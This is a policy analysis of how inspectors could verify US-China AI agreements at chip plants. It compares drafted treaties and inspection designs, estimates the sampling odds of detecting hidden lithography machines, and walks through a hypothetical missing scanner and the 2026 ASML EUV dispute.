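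Mutual inspection also lets each government answer a refusal with one of its own, so a dispute over one plant in Shanghai might close every plant in Arizona to inspectors. Supranational rules would reduce this risk, but under either design each government would suspect some of the inspectors of espionage.

Scholars in both countries expect much less for now than inspectors with legal authority. Sheehan thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably not possible at the moment. Xiao, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggests starting with emergency contact points between agencies in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Xiao also wants experts to be able to meet without fearing that it will make later travel harder. An engineer who had just reported a missing machine would have more reason for that fear than someone who had attended a seminar.

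Some of the hardest cases would involve plants owned by companies from neither country. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes some of the most advanced chips in the United States at its Arizona plant, and the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in China. Under American law, officials would first have to seek TSMC's consent to enter the Arizona plant. Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China, so a request from Chinese inspectors to enter that plant would cause a political dispute in Taipei as well as in Washington. The agreement would have to settle in advance who could refuse the inspectors entry.

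## Who does the inspecting in proposed AI agreements?

Researchers have drafted several international agreements on AI, some of which would put inspectors in chip plants. The usual model is the IAEA, which *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes as one of the most frequent examples in proposals for a body to enforce AI rules. Robinson wants the United States and China to start negotiating at once so that the UN can convene a first version by 2028. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends applying the IAEA's mix of site visits, cameras, satellite images and material accounting to AI hardware. The drafts below borrow mainly from the IAEA, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the missile treaties, so comparing them with ABACC and Euratom is an analogy.

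The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation whose researchers fear that superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) would wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to stop anyone from building it. The agreement would go much further than a limit on lithography machines, because it would also ban large training runs, gather most AI chips into declared data centres and restrict some research. But it covers chip plants too, and its governing council starts with two members, so it faces the same problem as a lithography inspectorate.

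### A council of two

The United States and China would form the Executive Council, which could admit other countries later. The Council would set policy, adopt the budget and appoint a Director-General. Under the Director-General, a Coalition Technical Body would propose the inspection rules, collect declarations and coordinate the monitoring.

The Council decides by consensus. Under the draft, "if consensus cannot be reached, the proposed changes are not adopted." Either member can also veto the Technical Body's decisions. In an emergency the Director-General can change some limits at once, such as the permitted size of a training run, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

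Scher and colleagues reason that the United States and China would dominate any AI agreement anyway, and that a small council can adapt faster. They also point out that requiring consensus makes the rules hard to weaken. That would be useful for a ceiling on machines, because neither country could raise it alone, but consensus works badly for inspections, where inaction helps the country under suspicion.

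Most of the inspectors would work for their own governments. The Technical Body would have its own staff, but the United States and China would each run a separate verification effort that included its intelligence agencies. The Technical Body would have to pass everything it learned to both governments, unfiltered. This would prevent a deadlocked council from leaving either government without a report, as happened in Korea.

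Some of these inspectors could block training runs. Medium-sized runs could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had both approved them in writing, so a single Chinese inspector could stop an American company from training a model in Texas. ABACC and Euratom inspectors have no comparable power over nuclear plants.

Visits to suspicious sites are much harder to arrange. Any member country can request a "challenge inspection", but the Council must approve it by consensus, and nothing in the draft stops the accused country from voting. After approval, the host has 24 hours to open the site, and foreign officials may search people and vehicles leaving it during that time. The accuser and the accused must both approve the inspectors, and either may reject any number of candidates. Each country can receive at most 20 such inspections a year.

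Scher and colleagues say they modelled this on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they reversed its default. Under the Convention, a visit goes ahead unless a large majority objects. Surprise visits under the INF Treaty didn't need the inspected country's consent either. If the draft barred the accused member from voting, the other council member could order up to 20 visits a year on its own.

### Chip plants in the draft

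The Technical Body would coordinate monitoring of AI chips from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a declared data centre. An annex, not yet written, would define which plants inspectors would monitor and how.

The draft's definition of chipmaking equipment includes every kind of lithography machine used to make AI chips, but the commentary suggests starting with a few key inputs and names only EUV machines. That would miss almost all of China's machines, so the annex would have to name immersion DUV machines too.

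The default rule for chip plants is stricter than the one for challenge inspections. A plant that inspectors cannot monitor must stop making AI chips until the Technical Body declares the monitoring acceptable. A company that kept inspectors out would lose production, so it has a strong reason to cooperate. But the draft doesn't specify who decides that monitoring has failed. And because either country can veto the Technical Body's decisions, Washington could stop a SMIC plant from resuming AI chip production even after the inspectors were satisfied, and Beijing could do the same to an Intel plant.

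Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the Council's consensus, even between members of the agreement. If the Netherlands joined, ASML could not deliver a scanner to SMIC without Washington's consent, or to Intel without Beijing's. Scher and colleagues are stricter about equipment than about chips because equipment lasts longer, and a country might build up its plants while in the agreement and then leave. The United States already has much of this power over SMIC through export controls. China has no comparable power over Intel, so the clause would be a gain for Beijing and very hard to get through Congress.

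A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or permanently disable its advanced chipmaking equipment. Neither superpower seems likely to do this. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice, and cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty despite the sanctions that followed.

They also suggest that TSMC's plants in Taiwan, which make most of the world's advanced AI chips, could be inspected under an arrangement like the one for Taiwan's nuclear sites. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the IAEA inspects those sites under an arrangement that includes the United States. Taipei would probably find IAEA-style officials much easier to accept than inspectors from Beijing.

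### Fewer foreigners at sensitive sites

The draft allows different rules for data centres depending on how sensitive they are. More sensitive sites might have more automated checks and "less extensive physical access for foreign inspectors". Scher and colleagues have in mind armed forces and intelligence agencies, which may own large computers that have nothing to do with AI. They admit that unequal rules could damage the agreement if countries saw them as unfair.

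This provision does not apply to chip plants, but it would be tempting to extend it to a plant with military customers. The American exception to IAEA access can close such places to inspectors altogether. Extending this provision would be better because cameras and exposure counters would stay in place. Each government would still want to call its most important plant sensitive, and inspectors would still need to walk through the site occasionally to look for undeclared machines.

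### A council of fifteen

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shares much of its wording with the agreement by Scher and colleagues but provides for more members and a much more independent agency. The agency's council has 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, without their vetoes, and ten elected countries.

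A challenge inspection needs majority approval, which means eight votes if every member votes. The agency itself monitors declared sites. It does not share what it learns about declared training runs unless it finds a violation, whereas the Technical Body in the other draft reports everything to the US and Chinese governments.

This agency could order an inspection in Shanghai over China's objection, or in Arizona over America's, so neither country is likely to join it. The two-member council is easier to accept only because it can't order an inspection over a member's objection.

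### Instruments and neutral ground

Two longer reports focus on how to check compliance. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask how the American and Chinese governments could each confirm that the other was keeping a bilateral agreement. They assume that a cheating government might spend billions of dollars to fool the inspectors.

Scher and Thiergart propose following AI chips from the plant onwards, because a secret data centre may be too easy to hide. Fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced AI chips. Inspectors there would check that each plant had the capacity it claimed and was not making or shipping chips without permission. They would use cameras, stock audits and interviews with employees. Scher and Thiergart think tracking critical equipment such as EUV machines could probably prevent secret chip production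 for years. That argument is less convincing for China, which makes AI chips without EUV.

They also argue that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. This suits lithography well, since an inspector can count scanners today, while tamper-proof chips that report their own location will take years to develop. But they leave collective decision-making out of their report, so they don't cover what happens when the two governments disagree about what an inspector saw.

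*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, pays more attention to the secrets inspectors might learn. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors partly because he feared they would expose the security apparatus that protected him. A chip plant could likewise keep a room locked to protect a trade secret or conceal a military order rather than to hide an extra machine.

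Harack and colleagues would have people check the equipment thoroughly at the start and then rely on it for most later checks. Engineers from both countries would examine each device together in a shared facility, because if one country tested it alone, the other might suspect tampering. A seal would show whether anyone opened the device afterwards. For AI chips, an inspector might also have to attend every repair, and Harack and colleagues want more research on how much that would slow the work. Attending the twice-yearly maintenance of a lithography machine would be easier.

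Harack and colleagues' most useful idea for chip plants is a computing centre in a neutral country, with hardware that both sides have inspected. The inspected country would send it encrypted records. A program agreed on by both governments would test the records and report only the result, and the centre would then delete the data. No existing system does all of this, though the researchers think current hardware could come close.

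The same method might show whether a scanner was printing AI processors or phone chips without revealing the design. SMIC or Intel would submit the pattern file, and both governments would learn only the type of chip. Someone would still have to confirm that the file matched the mask, the patterned plate inside the machine. If one country rejected the result, a second neutral centre could repeat the test, as Harack and colleagues suggest for politically disputed cases. Repeating the test could settle a dispute about the data, but it wouldn't show whether a plant had hidden a machine.

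### An agency without China

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes building an International AI Agency gradually. Governments would first test advanced models through their own AI safety institutes, then share the results, agree on standards and monitor compliance remotely. Trial inspections of data centres would come last, and inspectors might check only a few randomly chosen chips for tampering. Belfield notes that the IAEA took about 13 years to agree on its model for inspections.

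The agency would inspect companies and sites. A rival proposal by Trager and others would certify whole countries, modeled on the international bodies for aviation and shipping. The difference loosely resembles the one between Euratom, which deals directly with operators, and ABACC, which relies on national authorities, though ABACC's inspectors also visit the plants.

Belfield proposes denying advanced AI chips to countries that do not meet the agency's standards, to give them a reason to join. Inspectors could randomly audit suppliers, from chip plants to data centres. But Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, because of US-China rivalry, China's objections to export controls and fears of Chinese espionage. Such an agency could check TSMC, Samsung and ASML, which a bilateral agency could not, but it would have no access to SMIC.

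### Who decides when the two disagree?

| Proposal | Inspectors | Who can order a visit | Who settles a dispute | Chip plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Mostly American and Chinese national teams | For suspicious sites, both council members together | The same two members | Monitored; equipment sales need both members' consent |
| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | A new agency's staff | A majority of 15 council members | The council, and a conference of all members | A division for manufacturing safeguards |
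| Scher and Thiergart | International inspectors | Outside the report's scope | Outside the report's scope | Inspections, cameras, audits and interviews |
| Harack and colleagues | Engineers from both sides | Automatic recheck if a sealed unit loses contact | Repeat tests at neutral centres | A place to check that hardware matches its design |
| Belfield | A new agency's staff | The agency, after trials | Members withhold chips from countries that fail | Random audits |

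Under Scher and colleagues' dispute procedure, a country accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the accuser isn't satisfied, it can go to the Executive Council, which may order more monitoring, demand that the accused give up hardware or call for sanctions. If there are only two members, the accused can block any of these measures.

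As a last resort, the accuser may still take "Protective Actions" if it has "credible evidence" of a serious violation. These range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. It should try milder steps such as sanctions first, unless time is short. The other members promise not to retaliate against measured action. The Council reviews afterwards whether the action was justified, but the country that acted has a veto over that review too.

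Scher and colleagues hope the short deadlines will persuade countries to wait for a ruling before they act. If the Council is deadlocked, no ruling will come, so under this timetable the two countries could go from a complaint to a possible attack within weeks. Under ABACC's treaty, by contrast, the injured country may only end or suspend the treaty.

A safer rule could build on the Director-General's emergency powers. The draft lets the Director-General tighten a training limit for 30 days without waiting for the Council. It could also let the Director-General order an inspection of a chip plant unless both members object. A neutral official would then decide only whether inspectors go in. The draft would still need a way to settle disputed findings. Because the Council appoints the Director-General by consensus, either country could also keep the post empty.

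### Is it too early to plan inspections?

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear arms control, where experts can measure physical objects against agreed standards. Nobody has a comparable way to detect harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens. This is a strong objection to treaties that depend on judging what a model will do, but a much weaker one to counting lithography machines, which inspectors can see and measure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that detectors at a border can pick up nuclear material but not AI chips. That is a reason to watch the few plants that make the chips, though inspectors could not find a hidden lithography machine by its radiation either.

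An agreement may also be unnecessary. Scher and Thiergart accept that the United States could regulate advanced AI at home, at least for a while, if it kept its lead through export controls and very strong security. But a year later, Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

Belfield answers three objections to an "IAEA for AI". The first is that governments don't agree on the danger of AI as they did on the danger of nuclear weapons. Belfield replies that the main powers already see advanced AI as a security problem, and that tests of new models will supply better evidence. The second objection is that software is intangible. Belfield replies that training AI takes huge amounts of equipment and electricity, and that many steps in the supply chain depend on one to three companies. The third is that the IAEA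 has failed, but Belfield responds that most assessments find it very successful. The second reply is the strongest, and it applies even better to lithography scanners than to data centres. The first is less persuasive, because two governments can both fear AI and still refuse each other's inspectors.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the United States nor China is worried enough to sign their agreement now, but they think leaders would change their minds if they understood the risk. They suggest starting with joint statements, research on verification and limited declarations. The two countries would then exchange confidential reports each year on their most consequential AI systems and data centres, and negotiate over chip production only after that.

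They also warn against waiting, because AI chips will spread and governments may build secret facilities. Waiting poses a similar problem for lithography, because Chinese companies may build more of their own machines in the meantime. A list of scanners could therefore be among the first-stage declarations. Inspectors could check it more easily than a report on what an AI system can do.

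## How would each design handle one missing lithography machine?

Suppose the United States and China have each declared 200 immersion DUV machines, and inspectors check 20 at random in each country every three months. At a plant near Shanghai, inspectors find that a declared machine is missing from its bay. The manager says the company scrapped it in January and forgot to take it off the list. This hypothetical would work the same way if Chinese inspectors found a machine missing in Arizona.

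The manager may well be telling the truth. People forget things, as the workers at Lingen forgot two containers of uranium. But the machine could also be running in an undeclared workshop, and one gap in a sample of 20 makes it more likely that other machines on the list are missing. If ten of the 200 machines were missing, inspectors would find exactly one gap about 40 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent if only this one were missing. Washington would therefore probably worry more about the 180 machines nobody had checked than about this one.

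### The odds of finding a gap

Take the case of two missing machines. The first escapes if it is among the 180 that inspectors don't pick, a chance of 180 in 200. The second then escapes with a chance of 179 in 199. Multiplying the two gives 0.81, so the inspectors have a 19 percent chance of finding at least one gap. For a list of N machines with m missing and n checked, the formula is:

chance of finding a gap = 1 − [(N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × …], with m fractions inside the brackets.

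If inspectors draw a new random sample each round, the missing machines have an 81 percent chance of going undetected in any one round and a 43 percent chance (0.81⁴) of going undetected in all four. The inspectors therefore have a 57 percent chance of finding a gap.

| Machines missing out of 200 | One round of 20 | Two rounds | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 19% | 34% |
| 2 | 19% | 34% | 57% |
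| 5 | 41% | 66% | 88% |
| 10 | 66% | 88% | 99% |

A year of sampling would almost certainly expose a country that hid ten machines, but it could easily miss one or two. To have a 90 percent chance of catching at least one of two missing machines in a single round, inspectors would need to check 137 of the 200.

Inspectors could raise the yearly chance of finding a gap when two machines are missing from 57 to 64 percent by skipping machines they had already checked. But the host would then know which machines it could safely move, so it is better to draw from all the machines each round. Inspectors would save a lot of travel by instead counting every machine at a few plants. Suppose 20 plants hold ten machines each and inspectors visit two plants per round. They would still have a 19 percent chance of finding a gap if the two missing machines came from different plants, but only 10 percent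 if both came from the same plant, which is what a careful cheater would choose.

Now suppose the host blocks two of the four rounds, perhaps by delaying visas. With two machines missing, the chance that inspectors find an empty bay falls from 57 to 34 percent. If the host can instead refuse access to one plant of its choice, it can close the plant with the empty bays, and the chance falls to zero however many rounds it allows. Negotiators should therefore give up some visits before they give up access to any declared plant.

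A refusal is some evidence of cheating. Suppose Washington initially sees a 10 percent chance that China is hiding two machines. Honest plants refuse for ordinary reasons, such as protecting a trade secret, in 2 percent of rounds. A cheating host refuses for those reasons too, and also whenever the draw includes a missing machine, so it refuses in about 21 percent of rounds. After one refusal, Washington should raise its estimate of cheating from 10 to about 53 percent. If honest plants refused in 20 percent of rounds, the same refusal would raise it to only 16 percent. The two countries would learn much more from a refusal if they had already agreed what a plant may cover up, because honest operators would then rarely need to refuse.

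### What disappears first

To check the manager's story, the inspectors want to examine the remains of the machine, its exposure log and the gate records, and to interview the people who took it apart. Some of this evidence would last for months, but some could disappear within hours.

Whole machines are slow to move and install. An advanced EUV machine weighs about 180 tons and is about the size of a school bus, according to the Reuters report *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China* (Shah, Dey and Peverieri). The first commercial machine of a newer type, High NA, reached Intel in more than 250 crates, which were packed into 43 freight containers and carried by several cargo planes and then 20 trucks. An ASML spokesperson said 250 engineers took six months to install the first 150-tonne system (Taipei Times, 2024).

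Intel has also moved an EUV machine from one of its plants to another, which is closer to what a cheater would have to do. The machine went from Oregon to Ireland in pieces of up to 15 tonnes, on four Boeing 747s and more than 35 trucks, according to Evertiq's *An ASML EUV system arrives at Intel's fab in Ireland*. Intel had spent 18 months designing and preparing the building. A hundred ASML specialists supervised the installation, which had 700 connection points for power, chemicals and gases (Techzine's *Intel and ASML install first EUV lithography system in Europe*).

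An immersion DUV machine is smaller and simpler, so these figures are an upper limit for the machine in Shanghai. A plant might remove one within days, but a new site would need much longer to get it printing good chips. ASML offers a relocation service with its own engineers and equipment, and if the plant used it, ASML would have records of the move in the Netherlands. ASML's engineers also often carry out the twice-yearly maintenance, so its service records could show when an outsider last saw the machine.

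The manager would have to explain why the company scrapped a machine that still had a buyer. ASML has been buying back old machines since 1997, and its refurbished range now includes early models from the series that most Chinese immersion machines belong to. There could be an innocent explanation, since export controls might prevent a sale and a Chinese plant short of spare parts would have good reason to keep the pieces. In that case, though, the manager's company should be able to show the inspectors the pieces.

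Someone with the right password could alter an exposure log in minutes, so even the two-hour wait that ABACC's inspectors may face at the gate is too long. Someone could remove the wafers nearly as quickly. One of ASML's immersion models has processed up to 4,600 wafers in a day, according to ASML's *ArF light source*. A standard carrier holds 25 wafers and one person can lift it, so that day's output would fit into 184 carriers and probably one lorry.

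Witnesses are harder to hide. Dismantling a scanner takes a crew, and inspectors could ask each member separately what they did in January. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective ways of checking compliance with an AI agreement. However, a technician in either country would take a serious risk by contradicting their company in front of the other country's officials.

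Delay matters much less for the number of chips. If the missing machine were running elsewhere at 4,600 exposures a day, it would make about 32,000 in a week. A 7-nanometre wafer needs roughly 100 exposures on DUV machines, based on Fedasiuk and Torres's step counts, so that would be enough for about 320 finished wafers. The hidden workshop would also need all the other equipment of a chip plant. A week's delay would therefore do Washington very little military or commercial harm, though the inspectors could lose most of their evidence in that time.

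### Who could stop each step

| | Report of the empty bay | Handover of the log | Visit to the scrapyard | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABACC-style agency | Nobody | China's national authority | China's national authority | Either country's members |
| Supranational inspectorate | Either board member | A split court, or the police | A split court, or the police | Either board member |
| Reciprocal inspection | Nobody | The Chinese government | The Chinese government | Nobody makes one |
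| Hybrid | Nobody, once the officers have sent it | Nobody, if a copy is already outside the plant | The neutral official, or the police | The neutral official reports facts only |

### Cross-inspection on ABACC's model

Two Americans on a mission for the joint agency find the empty bay on day 1, accompanied by an official from China's national authority. That evening they report to the Secretariat that they can't confirm the declaration. By day 2 the Secretariat's American and Chinese officers have both read the report, and the Secretary has sent it to all four members of the governing Commission. Washington can believe the machine is gone because two Americans looked for it, and Beijing has no reason to dispute that the bay is empty because its own official was there.

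Getting the log takes longer. The inspectors ask the manager for it on day 1, and he refers them to the national authority, which hands over a neat set of records on day 5. The records date the last exposure to January, but Washington can't tell whether someone wrote them then or on day 3. Beijing may not know either, since the company could have fooled its own government.

The manager says the remains went to a scrapyard in the next province. The Secretariat can send inspectors to any declared plant without a vote, but nobody declared the scrapyard. On day 6, the Secretariat therefore asks the Chinese authority for permission, which is how ABACC got into Argentina's half-dismantled reprocessing plant. If China agrees, the inspectors might find the lens on day 9, match its serial number with ASML's records and close the case.

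If China refuses to let inspectors into the scrapyard, the Commission meets on day 14 and splits two against two. Each government then has to judge for itself. The empty bay and China's refusal give the United States considerable information, but no one can tell it what the scrapyard contains.

### A supranational inspectorate with two members

This inspectorate has the best start if the company obeys the law. On day 1 its inspectors order the company to hand over the log, and the company can't refer them to a ministry. They could have the log that afternoon, before anyone in Beijing has decided what to tell them. The law also covers anyone who holds a declared machine or its parts, so the inspectors can go to the scrapyard on day 2.

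If the company refuses, the inspectors go to court on day 2. Suppose the court has one American and one Chinese judge, who take turns as president, and the president has three days to rule, as in Euratom. If the American is president, the inspectors might get their order on day 5, but they would then need the Shanghai police to enforce it. They might not get an order at all if the Chinese judge is president. In either case, the plant will have had sole access to the log for four days.

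The inspectors work for the new body, so their report goes to its director and then to a board with one American and one Chinese member. If the board has to agree to release a report, the Chinese member can block it. Washington could then still be waiting on day 14 for official news of the empty bay, which it would have received by day 2 under any of the other designs. It would probably hear unofficially from an American on the staff, and Beijing would take the leak as proof that the American staff were spies.

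The treaty could prevent this by sending every report to both governments at once. Even then, the board would tie on whether China had broken the agreement. Washington would have better records than an ABACC-style agency could get, but would doubt anything Chinese staff had handled. Beijing would have similar doubts about material handled by American staff.

### Reciprocal inspection with quotas

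Under mutual inspection, the inspectors are US government officers, so Washington learns within hours that a machine is missing. The officers and their Chinese escorts sign a factual report, in which China adds a statement that the company scrapped the machine in January.

On day 2 Washington can order another visit without asking anyone. With one machine in 20 missing, a sensible next step would be to count every machine at the company's other plants, and China could stop this only by openly breaking the agreement. If Washington has a quota of 18 visits a year, it would have plenty left in March but might have none in December.

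The American officers may visit only sites on the list, so they couldn't inspect the machine's remains if those were in a scrapyard 50 kilometres away. They also couldn't inspect the log unless the treaty mentions it. The two governments meet on day 20 and exchange statements. By then Beijing has sent its own officers to a plant in Arizona, where they have found a serial number that doesn't match.

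Under mutual inspection, Washington can fully trust its own inspectors' report that the machine's bay is empty. Beijing can believe that the Americans are exaggerating a clerical error, and it may be right. Japan and the Netherlands, which might have limited their own sales in return for the agreement, receive two conflicting accounts and can't check either.

### National inspectors, a joint secretariat and a neutral tie-breaker

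A hybrid would keep the national officers and add a small joint secretariat to store declarations and encrypted copies of machine data. It would also have a neutral official from a third country, with a deputy, both chosen before any dispute began.

On day 1 the American officers send the same report to Washington, Beijing and the secretariat. Each machine's exposure counter and the plant's gate cameras have been sending data to the secretariat since the agreement started, so nobody has to ask the manager for it. The secretariat unlocks the records for this machine. If the counter stopped in January and the cameras show large crates leaving in February, the company's account is more plausible, though where the crates went is still unknown.

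The company has until day 3 to show the machine's remains. If China objects to a visit to the scrapyard, the neutral official has one day to decide whether the inspectors may go. If the official has not decided by day 4, they may go. American officers, Chinese escorts and an engineer from the secretariat arrive on day 5. On day 10 the neutral official states what the inspectors found, without ruling on whether China broke the agreement.

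China can still refuse inspectors entry, as any host can. Both China and the United States could also put pressure on the neutral official's home country. But the United States would have its own officers' account and a record that the plant couldn't alter. China would have someone other than an American to tell it whether the complaint was reasonable, which should matter if the company had deceived the Chinese government.

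This timetable somewhat overstates the hybrid's advantage, because much of the hybrid's speed comes from the stored data and the right to visit the scrapyard, and an ABACC-style agency or a reciprocal treaty could have both. The neutral official makes a difference only when the two governments disagree about access or about what the inspectors saw. No one has tried the whole combination, and the secretariat would hold a lot of data that chip companies would strongly object to storing in one place.

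### The EUV machine that may never have left

In June 2026 the United States and ASML disagreed about whether an EUV lithography machine had reached China, and they had no inspector whom both accepted. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told senior ASML executives in a series of meetings that Washington believed one could be operating there. ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine, or any part specially designed for one, to China (Gore-Langton 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*).

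ASML's defence looked a lot like a declared inventory. An internal presentation described by Bloomberg listed 314 EUV machines in operation and 26 retired, with none in China. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*, the presentation also said that the machines communicate with ASML continuously and that customers can't dismantle, move and reinstall one without ASML's help.

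Anonymous American officials said they had information that ASML had exported equipment associated with EUV, including systems for transporting the machines. ASML denied this too. The officials wouldn't show Bloomberg any evidence because it was too sensitive. ASML hadn't received any either, according to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?*.

The claim that a complete ASML machine reached China is probably wrong. It would have meant moving 180 tons of equipment unnoticed and then running it without ASML's servicing. Many industry experts told The Economist much the same, though some thought parts could have arrived through suppliers or other third parties. People briefed on the claim called it "unverified" yet "not unfounded", which is hard for anyone else to assess.

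Both sides also had interests at stake. The claim, if true, would be disastrous for ASML, and some Europeans suspected that Washington was using the claim to push the company into moving business to the United States. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told The Economist on 2 July that his government was not investigating. So nobody independent compared the American evidence with ASML's records, which each side kept to itself. A neutral official could at least have looked at the American evidence in private and said whether it justified an inspection.

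Verdict, citing Bloomberg, noted that it was unclear what would have satisfied Washington. ASML would find it hard to clear itself. If one of the 340 machines were missing, the sampling formula gives a random check of 34 only a 10 percent chance of finding the gap, so inspectors would have to see them all. They could sensibly start with the 26 retired machines, which presumably no longer send data to ASML. The checks would take them to plants in places such as Taiwan, South Korea and Ireland, where an inspectorate limited to the United States and China would have no access.

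Even a complete count of ASML's machines would leave out those built by others. In December 2025 Reuters reported that former ASML engineers had finished a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen early that year, though it had not yet made working chips. An American intelligence report of an EUV machine in China could conceivably refer to that prototype. Inspectors could find out only by visiting the laboratory, which would not be on any list of chip plants unless the agreement covered prototypes.

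According to *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026), by November the American pressure on ASML centred on the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would in effect stop the company from selling new chipmaking machines to China and servicing those already there. If the bill passes and the White House enforces it, ASML's engineers will stop visiting plants like the one in the invented case, and inspectors who find an empty bay will have no recent service record to compare with the manager's story.
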